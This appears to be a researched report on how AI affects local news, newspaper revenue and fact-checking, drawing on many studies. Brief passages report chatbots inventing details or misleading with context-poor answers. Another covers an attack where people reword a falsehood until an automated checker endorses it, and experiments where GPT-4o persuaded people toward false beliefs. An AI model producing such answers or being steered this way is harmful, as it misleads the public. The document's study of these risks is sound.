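The federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to the reporters. CISA, the FBI and the State Department had cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence campaigns with private companies, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

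Smaller races got less attention. FactCheck.org, one of the main American fact-checking groups, concentrated on congressional races that either party could win (Robertson, Farley and Cuno-Booth, 2026, *Common Themes in the 2026 Midterms*). Its staff write about only a fraction of the ads they watch (Gore, Cuno-Booth and McDonald, 2026, *The 2026 FactCheck Awards*). In Oregon, Jonathan Lockwood posted a series of AI videos while running in a Republican primary for the House of Representatives in May. In July, the state's public broadcaster reported that officials were investigating whether he had broken a disclosure law (OPB, 2026). He had already lost the primary, but if he had won, any penalty would have come after the vote.

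No one has documented an AI fabrication that went unchecked until the vote in a 2026 county or town race. Such fabrications may be rare, or nobody may have been there to document them.

No one has shown that AI-made material changed a result in the midterms. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that its effect on the election was yet to be seen, and the later totals measure only spending.

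### Germany, France and Slovakia

Before Germany's national election in February 2025, Recorded Future found 94 sites from the Dougan network aimed at the country. France then faced a similar effort before its 2026 municipal elections. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, found 85 sham outlets that had published thousands of articles and were still active in November 2025, according to Euronews (2025). These figures again measure only production, so they show that Russian operators will imitate local papers before local elections, but not that French voters read the articles.

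Slovakia's national election of September 2023 is a rare example of a fabrication spreading when journalists could not fully respond. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both quickly denounced it as fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law restricted election coverage in the last 48 hours, which made the recording harder to debunk widely. Šimečka's party came second. Many accounts blamed the recording, but nobody has shown that it cost him the election, since the race was already close and other false stories were circulating.

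## Is AI weakening newsrooms and fact-checkers further?

AI is reducing newspapers' income, mainly because search engines now answer questions that once sent people to newspapers' websites. Most of the fall in traffic to those sites probably has other causes, though AI's share seems to be growing. The spread of fakes might push readers towards a paper they trust, but the evidence comes from one large German newspaper, and a county weekly would gain little.

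### How a story pays for itself

Suppose the county reporter spends three days getting the payment records for the road contract. If her time costs the paper $200 a day, the story costs $600. Repeating her finding, that the brother's company made the lowest of three bids, takes one sentence and costs almost nothing. Economists call such information a public good because it is hard to stop people from using it without paying, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others.

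The paper recovers the story's $600 cost from visitors to its website. In an invented example, 10,000 visits might bring in $200 from advertising, at 2 cents each, and eight visitors might take out $60 subscriptions, adding $480. The story would earn $680, a profit of $80. If people got the result from an AI answer instead and visits fell by 30%, the story would earn about $476 and lose $124, which would give the paper a reason to skip the next one.

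Others repeated newspapers' facts for free long before AI. But a search engine or news aggregator that showed only a headline left people with a reason to click. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews research showing that visits to Spanish publishers fell when Google News was unavailable in Spain. An AI answer can remove the reason to click, even when it links to the story.

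### The fall in visits

The Medill Local News Initiative reported in 2025 that web traffic to 100 of the largest newspapers had fallen by more than 45% in four years. Its 2026 report put the loss at about half.

The decline has continued this year. Culpepper (2026), in *Traffic is declining for local newspapers*, found that the most-visited local newspaper sites had less traffic in July, August and September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. PennLive, the website of the Patriot-News in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had 8.2 million visits in August, down a third from 12.5 million a year earlier, even though its August traffic was 78% higher than July's.

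The 50 largest national news sites in the United States also had 37% less traffic in July 2026 than in July 2024, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*. CNN's visits from search fell by 61%. The comparison exaggerates the trend, because July 2024 was an extraordinary month for news, when Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot at Donald Trump.

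Some small papers have found ways to gain visits. The Cape Coral Breeze, a Florida weekly, raised its traffic by 139% in August with a contest in which readers voted for their favourite local businesses. Contests can help pay for reporting, but they don't check facts. The Cornell Daily Sun, a student paper, gained a million visits in September, when it broke the story of a lawsuit. Original reporting can therefore still attract many readers, though few stories about a county's road contracts will.

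### How much of the loss is due to AI?

Google began showing AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries, to all its American users in May 2024, roughly three years into the four-year period in Medill's 2025 comparison. Facebook made news less visible over the same period, and the comparison starts during the pandemic, when people were probably reading more news than usual. *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) reports that local broadcasters in the Chicago area also lost much of their audience between 2024 and 2026. AI summaries in search results can't explain much of that loss.

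The simplest evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to websites comes from the Pew Research Center, which tracked the browsing of nearly 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to those without one, according to Tech-Now's *Google AI Overviews Slash Click-Through Rates Almost in Half*. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google may tend to show them for questions that people would have answered from the results page anyway.

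Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan avoided that problem by comparing different languages of Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not introduce them by default in the European Union until early 2025. They took about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French, and tracked visits from search engines through 2024. The English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

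The effect on people who saw summaries must have been larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss had occurred there, American search visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. The actual American decline was probably smaller, because Google also introduced the summaries in other countries later that year.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) has since measured the effect directly in an experiment. The researchers recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks per search on ordinary results when the extension hid the summary and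 0.38 when they could see it, so seeing the summary reduced clicks by 38%. On searches that did not trigger one, the two groups clicked equally often. The researchers gave a slightly higher figure of 39.8% in ProMarket that August.

People who saw the summaries searched no more than those who didn't, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. They were also no happier with their search results. Links inside the summaries supplied only about 8% of all clicks.

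These results suggest a rough limit on how much of newspapers' losses the summaries explain. Summaries appeared on 42% of searches and reduced clicks on those searches by 38%. If searches with and without a summary would otherwise produce the same number of clicks, that means about 16% fewer clicks overall. A newspaper that got all its visits from search would therefore lose about 16% of them, roughly a third of the fall that Medill measured. Most papers also get visits from social media, newsletters and people who go straight to the site, so the summaries probably explain less than a third.

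This estimate is limited because the experiment covered searches of every kind on desktop computers and left out people who ask a chatbot instead of searching. None of these studies measured visits to county papers. Abu-Fadel reports that generative AI sends the 50 largest news sites just 0.4% of their visits, but that figure doesn't measure how much traffic chatbots take away.

AI's share is likely to grow. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, and those who kept using it clicked through to other sites much less often than people using ordinary search. This result is only suggestive, because many participants left the study or tried to get around the extension. Culpepper links the past year's losses at local papers to falling referrals from Google. Facebook's retreat from news was mostly over by then.

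Some sites may gain from AI search. Research that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found that Reddit communities had more comments, from more people, after AI Overviews appeared, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. If so, AI search is moving readers from organisations that pay reporters to forums where anyone can post a rumour.

### Can publishers make AI companies pay?

Large publishers have licensed their work to AI companies. In 2024 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed an agreement with OpenAI that the Journal reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A weekly with 1,500 subscribers has little bargaining power, because a chatbot without its stories is hardly worse for most users. Agarwal and Sen warn in ProMarket that licensing could therefore concentrate both money and visibility among publishers that are already powerful. Licensing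 also doesn't replace the casual visitors who might have become subscribers.

American copyright law protects the wording of a story but not the facts in it, which limits what small papers could win in court. An AI system that reports the lowest bid in its own words may not infringe copyright, even though the paper spent three days getting that fact. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies over training on copyrighted books, though one wrote that harm to the market for the originals could lead to a different result in other cases. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies. Those cases were about how companies built their models. Newspapers lose visits when a search engine looks up their current stories and summarises them, which is a different use. Agarwal and Sen suggest that their measurements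 could matter if courts consider how far an AI answer replaces a visit to the original.

UK regulators have pushed to let publishers keep their work out of Google's summaries, and Google plans to test such controls in the UK before offering them worldwide. *Study*, Stronach's article for the trade site MediaCat, quotes the competition lawyer Tim Cowen, who says the rules provide no "mechanism for monetisation". Opting out also does little to bring readers back. If Google can build a summary from other sources, people will still see it at the top of the page and click less.

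Canada passed a law in 2023 to make Google and Meta pay for news. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram instead, so Canadian papers lost the readers who had come from there.

### Newspapers that replace reporters with AI

A widely shared story about newspapers replacing their reporters with AI is false. On 25 June 2026, a website called The Editorial claimed that an Alabama company had bought 47 weekly newspapers, replaced their journalists with AI and closed them all after readers and advertisers left. The article described a retired teacher in one town who now printed a newsletter at home for 73 subscribers.

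Tom Arenberg, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, traced the story in BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026). The company did not exist, and the article was apparently AI-written. Arenberg could not confirm that The Editorial's reporters existed either. The site removed the article within days, citing "fabricated specifics not supported by sources", and later disappeared. By then the story had spread. *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* reports that its writer had passed it on to newsletter subscribers as "a horrifying story", then withdrew it after a warning that it seemed to be false.

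The papers named in the article were still publishing, so the story was easy to disprove. One, the Shelby County Reporter, won a state press award two days after the article announced its closure, and its publisher could deny the story. If someone invented a story about papers that really had closed, there might be no publisher left to deny it.

*After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that executives at McClatchy, which owns the Merced Sun-Star, told employees in November 2026 that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. McClatchy had already cut its newsrooms, so AI is not the original reason for those losses. But a company that reorganises around AI has less reason to rehire reporters if its finances improve.

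Many newspapers that still have reporters also publish AI-written text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) used AI-detection software to find such text. Of the 100 flagged articles they read, only five disclosed any use of AI. At the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-written text. Detection software can't show whether AI replaced a reporter or edited the reporter's sentences, so these figures don't measure how much checking newsrooms have lost. They do matter for trust, since Edgerly and Franklin found that people in the Chicago area distrust AI news.

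### A model of how the supply of facts could collapse

Joseph Stiglitz, who won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of information, expects AI to reduce the supply of new facts unless governments intervene. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) set out the argument as a mathematical model in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*.

In the model, producers such as newspapers earn money only from the time that people spend visiting them. AI and other platforms capture a share of that time, written λ (lambda), and the producers earn nothing from it. New information adds to a stock that loses value as it goes out of date. In the simplest case, where everything published is true, the numbers that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use to draw their graphs give:

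new information = (1 − λ) × value of new information ÷ cost of finding it

The value of reporting relative to its cost depends on how much people already know, and is highest somewhere between very little and a great deal. A reporter who knows nothing about a county's contracts will find it hard to learn anything new, which makes reporting expensive, but when a great deal is already known, there is little left worth finding.

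Raising λ reduces what producers earn, so they produce less information and the stock shrinks. Solving the model with those same numbers gives a lasting stock of about 6.2 units when λ is 20% and about 5.0 when it is 40%, a fall of a fifth. Once λ passes roughly 50%, the stock runs down to zero, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an "information collapse". The 50% threshold comes from numbers they chose for illustration, so it isn't a forecast.

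A temporary loss can also become permanent. If the stock falls far enough, finding new facts becomes so expensive that producers give up, even if their share of people's attention later recovers. A county might reach that point when its last experienced reporter leaves, taking her contacts and her knowledge of old contracts.

#### Adding lies to the model

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet then let producers publish lies, which cost less than the truth. Some people can always recognise a lie and the rest never can. If both groups value information equally, the condition for producers to publish only the truth reduces to a simple sum:

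share of people who can recognise lies + cost of a lie as a share of the cost of the truth > 1

Suppose that 90% of people in one county can recognise lies, compared with 60% in another, and that a lie costs half as much as the truth. Adding the share of people who can recognise lies to the relative cost of a lie gives 1.4 and 1.1, so nobody lies in either county. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 30% of the cost of the truth, the sums fall to 1.2 and 0.9. There are still no lies in the first county, but about 59% of new information in the second is false under the same illustrative settings.

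That amplifies the harm from persuasive AI if local newspapers are what enable people to recognise lies. The model doesn't include this link because it takes the share of people who can recognise lies as given, though Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to lower it.

#### What the model leaves out

AI could also make reporting cheaper, for instance by helping a reporter search thousands of invoices. In the model, the overall effect of more efficient information processing could be good or bad, and only the loss of visits is harmful in every version.

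Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that AI's mistakes currently protect newspapers, because people who can't rely on an AI answer still check the original. That protection should weaken as AI improves. They also suggest that a single dominant AI company might avoid taking so much attention from its sources that they disappear, while competing companies might not.

In *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, the economist Wei Li (2025) objects that the model has not been fitted to real data, which leaves readers unsure "how large the effects might be". Researchers could start with the measured loss of clicks to AI summaries, but nobody has yet estimated how much reporting is lost for each lost visit.

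The model also leaves out subscriptions and reputation. Its producers face no later losses for lying, whereas a real newspaper that prints a fake loses some of its readers' trust. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that adding reputation might change their results.

### Fact-checkers

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that fact-checking, like reporting, is underfunded. Everyone benefits when somebody debunks a false recording, whether or not they paid for it, so too few people pay. An AI answer can also easily summarise a fact-check, because most readers want only the verdict.

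Losing those readers should cost fact-checkers less than newspapers, since few fact-checkers depend on advertising. The loss of Meta's payments in the United States probably hurt them more than AI search has. AI also gives them more work, because false articles cost far less to write than to check, as Huang and colleagues found.

### Do fakes make people value a newspaper they trust?

An experiment at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers, gives a more hopeful picture. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) invited the newspaper's readers to take a short quiz in February and March 2025. Of the 17,199 who took it, nearly all were subscribers. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify the AI-made ones. The others saw similar real pictures and had to name the countries where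 they were taken. The AI quiz was much harder, with 28% of answers correct compared with 88% in the other quiz.

People who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. They also trusted every news source slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet among the roughly 6,000 readers the researchers could track, those who had taken the AI quiz made about 2.5% more visits to the newspaper over the next three days. After five months, roughly 3% of the AI quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the others.

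Campante and colleagues explain this by comparing the newspaper with its alternatives. If fakes make everything online less reliable but a newspaper can catch some of them, its advantage over other sources grows even as people trust it a little less. The newspaper has to be good enough at catching fakes for this advantage to outweigh the general loss of trust. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, which obtained the Panama Papers, a huge leak of records about offshore companies, is probably good enough.

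The effect was small and may be hard to repeat. The rise in visits averaged only about 1.5% over two weeks. When the researchers surveyed a different group of readers in February 2026, the quiz no longer made people more worried, perhaps because many already knew how good the fakes were. The reduction in cancellations lasted longer, and the researchers value it at €456,000 a year.

### Could a county weekly gain in the same way?

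A small paper has the advantage of being local. In a September 2025 Pew survey that BirminghamWatch cites, 70% of people trusted local news organisations and 56% trusted national ones, though the local figure had been 82% ten years earlier. A local reporter who knows whom to ring can also sometimes expose a fake without special software.

Checking for fakes takes time, though, and the Merced Sun-Star's only full-time reporter would have little to spare. A paper that repeats a fake because nobody had time to check it would give worried readers a reason to stop reading it.

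The gain at the Süddeutsche Zeitung also came from people who already read it. The heaviest readers, who averaged about 11 visits a day, visited 2% more often after the AI quiz, while the lightest readers' visits did not change. The effect on cancellations also looked larger among heavy readers, but the groups were too small to be sure of the difference. Hardly anyone in Hopkins and Gorton's experiment accepted even a free newspaper, so worry about fakes would have to change people's habits a great deal to bring in new readers.

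Even if a small paper got the full gain, it would bring in little money. A weekly with 1,500 online subscribers paying $60 a year would keep 18 more of them if it retained an extra 1.2%, as the Süddeutsche Zeitung did. That is $1,080 a year, enough to pay its county reporter for about five days. And in a news desert, worried residents have no local paper to turn to.

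## Can AI do the checking that these institutions did?

AI can do much of the checking that relies on published information, faster and more cheaply than people can. It can do much less where nobody has published the facts, as often happens in counties without reporters.

Checking the post about the county clerk involves five tasks, all of which a county reporter does herself. She has to notice the post, compare it with existing records, judge whether it is true, create a record if none exists, and publish the result in a way that people will believe.

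### Noticing a claim worth checking

Software can scan far more public posts than any newsroom. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write Community Notes, and it sends those programs posts that users have questioned. X also runs its own AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The table shows what happened to posts from that writer's largest feed over 28 days in June 2026.

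| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the feed after at least one sign of doubt from a user | 682,889 |
| Passed a model that predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note | 116,649 |
| AI drafted a note | 76,787 |
| AI submitted a note for volunteers to rate | 8,981 |
| X displayed the note | 946 |

The prediction model filters out five posts in six, partly by dropping those that few people have seen, because a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it. This saves volunteers' time, but it would also filter out most rumours that only a few hundred neighbours see. If the post about the clerk is in a private Facebook group, outside software can't access it, though a resident might ring a reporter about it.

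A chatbot doesn't have to notice the post, because a resident who doubts it can ask. On X, people reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, X's chatbot, usually answers in public within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had questioned this way in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed Community Note, while Grok had answered more than 30,000 questions about them. Chatbots therefore respond to far more doubts than notes do, but a resident who already believes the rumour has no reason to ask.

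### Comparing the claim with records

If the county has put the three bids online, a chatbot can find and compare them in seconds. Chatbots' answers about the news have improved quickly, so test results soon go out of date.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, released the results of a BBC-led test in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The EBU wanted to repeat the test regularly, but Advanced Television's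 *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures.

By February 2026 the best chatbots could correctly answer over 90% of multiple-choice questions about the same day's news, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Mirac Suzgun and James Zou tested six models on 2,100 questions based on BBC reports. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when the models had to write their own answers. These scores aren't comparable with the EBU's, because the EBU's journalists also marked answers down for poor sourcing and missing context.

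When a model found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. In 39% of the wrong answers, the model had not found a relevant source, and in another 33% it had used a different source on the same subject. The models answered 79.3% of questions from the BBC's Hindi service correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. They could read Hindi well, but they often answered from English sources. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model gave the 10% it found on an English-language industry site instead of the 7% in the BBC's Hindi report.

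A small American county could have the same problem. If a chatbot can't find the county's bidding rules, it might give a neighbouring county's without telling the resident. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes something similar in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, after asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several chatbots described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information.

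People who have heard a rumour may also ask questions that assume it is true, such as "Why did the clerk skip the bidding?" Suzgun and Zou tested how AI models handle such questions by adding one subtle false detail to questions about American and Canadian news. Four leading models had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly, but with a false detail added, their accuracy fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

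| Model | Noticed the false detail | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

Grok 4 detected the false detail least often of these three, but it often found the correct facts anyway, which were on the BBC's website. If nobody has reported on the road contract, a chatbot that misses the false assumption will find nothing to correct it.

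Chatbots do better with well-known falsehoods. In August 2026 the American radio network NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). In January, 11 chatbots had repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The two tests used different questions, so comparing them can't show how much chatbots improved.

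### Judging whether it is true

Once a resident has the bids, someone must still decide whether "the clerk steered the contract" is a fair description. Professional fact-checkers often disagree about such questions. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand hired three of them to rate 188 posts from X. According to Wack and Warren, the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok 3, a 2025 model, agreed with them almost as often, 57.9% of the time. In an earlier version of the work, *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and the chatbot Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both rated.

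Older models had more trouble with finer judgements. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere asked 15 of them to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. The models did poorly, but improved when given carefully chosen evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

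Chatbots can also mislead with accurate answers. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that some accurate answers lacked context in ways that subtly legitimised conspiracy theories. An accurate answer about the road contract could mislead in the same way if it left out that the winning bid was the lowest.

One clear advantage of AI checkers is that they will confirm a true claim. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. PolitiFact rates claims "True" or "Mostly True" in only 11% of its articles. X doesn't display Community Notes that say a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. If the clerk were guilty and called an accurate post a lie, Grok could support the post, but a Community Note could not.

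However, AI is less reliable at verifying recordings and video. Full Fact found that Grok had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Only 5% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied were about whether an image or video was authentic, so their results are weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle a secret recording of the clerk.

#### When the checker is wrong

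Users often can't tell how Grok reached its verdict. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

AI fact-checking can do harm when its verdicts are wrong. In a 2024 experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, people became less likely to believe true headlines that an AI system had wrongly called false, according to the abstract in Complexity Digest.

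*Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) lists 32 risks. One is that someone who wants to spread a falsehood can reword it until the system rates it true, then publish that verdict as an endorsement. If a system wrongly accepts 5% of reworded versions and treats each one independently, the chance that it accepts at least one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Newspapers largely avoid this risk because a reporter would notice the same person repeatedly bringing her the same rumour.

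### Creating a record where none exists

If the county hasn't published the bids, someone has to obtain them. An AI agent can write and email a public-records request, follow up, and read hundreds of invoices. But if the county refuses, a person may have to take it to court. Some of the evidence may not exist on paper. A losing bidder might tell a reporter that the clerk had shown her own brother the other bidders' prices, but only if he trusts the reporter to protect him.

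AI is most useful when a recording exists and nobody has time to listen to it. Software can transcribe every commissioners' meeting that a county has filmed, and a reporter can then search ten years of meetings for the name of the brother's company. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, publishes searchable transcripts of state legislative hearings, along with votes and donations, on its Digital Democracy site. Software can't transcribe the meetings of a small county that keeps only brief written minutes.

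Many local journalists don't yet use AI for this kind of work. Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*. Most used AI to write headlines, summarise articles or suggest ideas, and six mentioned transcription. Hardly any used it to process data. The journalists also said that AI summaries contained factual errors that took time to fix.

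The researchers asked the journalists how they would report on local crime using hundreds of police press releases. Several said they would avoid such a story because they lacked the skills. The researchers then showed them videos of two experimental tools that collected the releases, put them into a spreadsheet and mapped the crimes. The journalists thought tools like these could take over repetitive work and leave more time for research and meeting people.

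The journalists were less hopeful that AI could replace those meetings, since most of their information came from people they could question. One used AI only at the start of an investigation, before "asking further questions to human beings". The interviews took place in mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since. But the journalists' main difficulties were a lack of training, time and confidence with data, which better software only partly solves. Their newspapers also still had reporters who could use the tools.

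### Publishing a finding that people believe

When a newspaper reports that the brother's company made the lowest bid, all its readers see the same finding. A chatbot answers each person privately and may give different people different answers.

On X, people decide whether the public sees fact-checking notes written by AI. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from volunteers. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones. The difference was about ten percentage points among centrists and smaller among people with stronger views, especially on the right.

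X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13% compared with 18% of the human ones. People had usually written their notes first, and those notes collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. These ratings measure how helpful readers find a note, which is not quite the same as its accuracy. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where new checkers are most needed.

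AI now writes most of the notes that people see on X. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, according to Miller and colleagues. Its notes took up only 22% of volunteers' ratings, because it avoided posts that were unlikely to get a note and deleted its notes when early ratings were poor. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86%.

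This is the best evidence so far that AI can add checking capacity, but some of that capacity may replace work that people have stopped doing. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated what would have happened to Community Notes if X had not introduced Grok, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. In the three months after Grok's launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than the earlier trend predicted. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also found that the number of displayed notes by human writers was far below its peak. If volunteers stop rating notes too, X will have nobody to decide which AI notes to display.

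In an experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A newspaper comment article by Reeves (2026), *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports a survey suggesting that readers' trust in an AI answer depends on the news organisations behind it. In a county whose only paper has closed, a chatbot has no trusted local paper to cite.

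### Talking people out of false beliefs

AI can also answer each reader's own reasons for believing a falsehood, which newspapers can't do. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, along with the evidence that had convinced them. Over three rounds, the model responded to that evidence with facts and arguments. A control group discussed something unrelated.

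The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since corrected the study. With the data they released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the effect is still about 20%.

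Later experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that the same technique can spread false beliefs about as effectively on average, but some of the results favoured the truth. When GPT-4o argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People's social media posts about a theory also changed much more when the model argued against it.

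These conversations relied on a lot of published evidence. Investigators, scientists and reporters have spent decades answering claims about the moon landings and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a resident tells the model that the clerk must be corrupt because her brother got the contract, it can reply that relatives sometimes win contracts fairly, but without the bids it can't show that the brother did.

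### Where would AI get its facts?

Critics can reasonably object that AI checkers depend on reporting that is disappearing, and that AI is helping to shrink it by keeping readers away from newspapers' websites. For example, Grok got some claims about the 2026 war in the Middle East wrong, but it answered others accurately and cited fact-checking groups such as Factnameh, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Factnameh, which works in Persian, published 92 checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April.

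AI could avoid some of this dependence by reading official records directly. A program could compare every payment the county makes with the contract that authorised it, which no weekly paper has the staff to do. AI could also help with the problem in Florida, where few residents saw public notices after local governments moved them to websites. An AI assistant could read the county website every morning and tell a resident that the commissioners will vote on her road that Thursday. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would bring people back to meetings.

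Official records can leave out important facts because the officials under scrutiny write them. The minutes may record that the commissioners chose the lowest bid without mentioning that the clerk had rejected a lower one for arriving ten minutes late. A reporter might learn about the lower bid from the company that submitted it, but a program that reads only the minutes would confirm the clerk's account.

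### Who controls the checker?

Thousands of newspapers once had separate owners, whereas a handful of companies run the most widely used chatbots. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) divide editorial authority into the right to decide what to publish, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the result. They argue that AI is moving editorial decisions from newsrooms to technology companies while making it harder to hold anyone responsible. If the county paper wrongly calls the clerk corrupt, she can ring its editor, but she may never find out if a chatbot makes the same claim in a private conversation.

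Company decisions also determine which evidence a chatbot uses. In Suzgun and Zou's test, every question came from a BBC report, but Claude never cited the BBC, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. The researchers think the BBC's restrictions on AI companies explain much of the difference. A resident reading an answer can't tell when a legal dispute has kept the best source out of it.

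X's system addresses part of this objection. Anyone who meets its standards can run an AI writer, X has published the code for its own writer, and volunteers' ratings determine which notes X displays. But of the outside and company accounts that had earned the right to submit notes, only 19 were still active, and X still sets the rules, including the one against displaying notes that confirm a true post.

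Competition between chatbots could provide another safeguard. When Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of the posts that Grok had rated, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't settle. A resident who asked two chatbots would therefore learn that some verdicts were doubtful, but not if both had relied on the same false post, which is most likely when little else is available.

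### Would an official fear a chatbot?

Newspapers seem to deter misconduct partly because people fear publicity, and a chatbot's answer on one resident's phone is much less frightening. A clerk whose misconduct it reveals can also dismiss it as a mistake, and people may believe her because chatbots do make mistakes. None of the studies of AI fact-checking measured whether it made anyone behave better.

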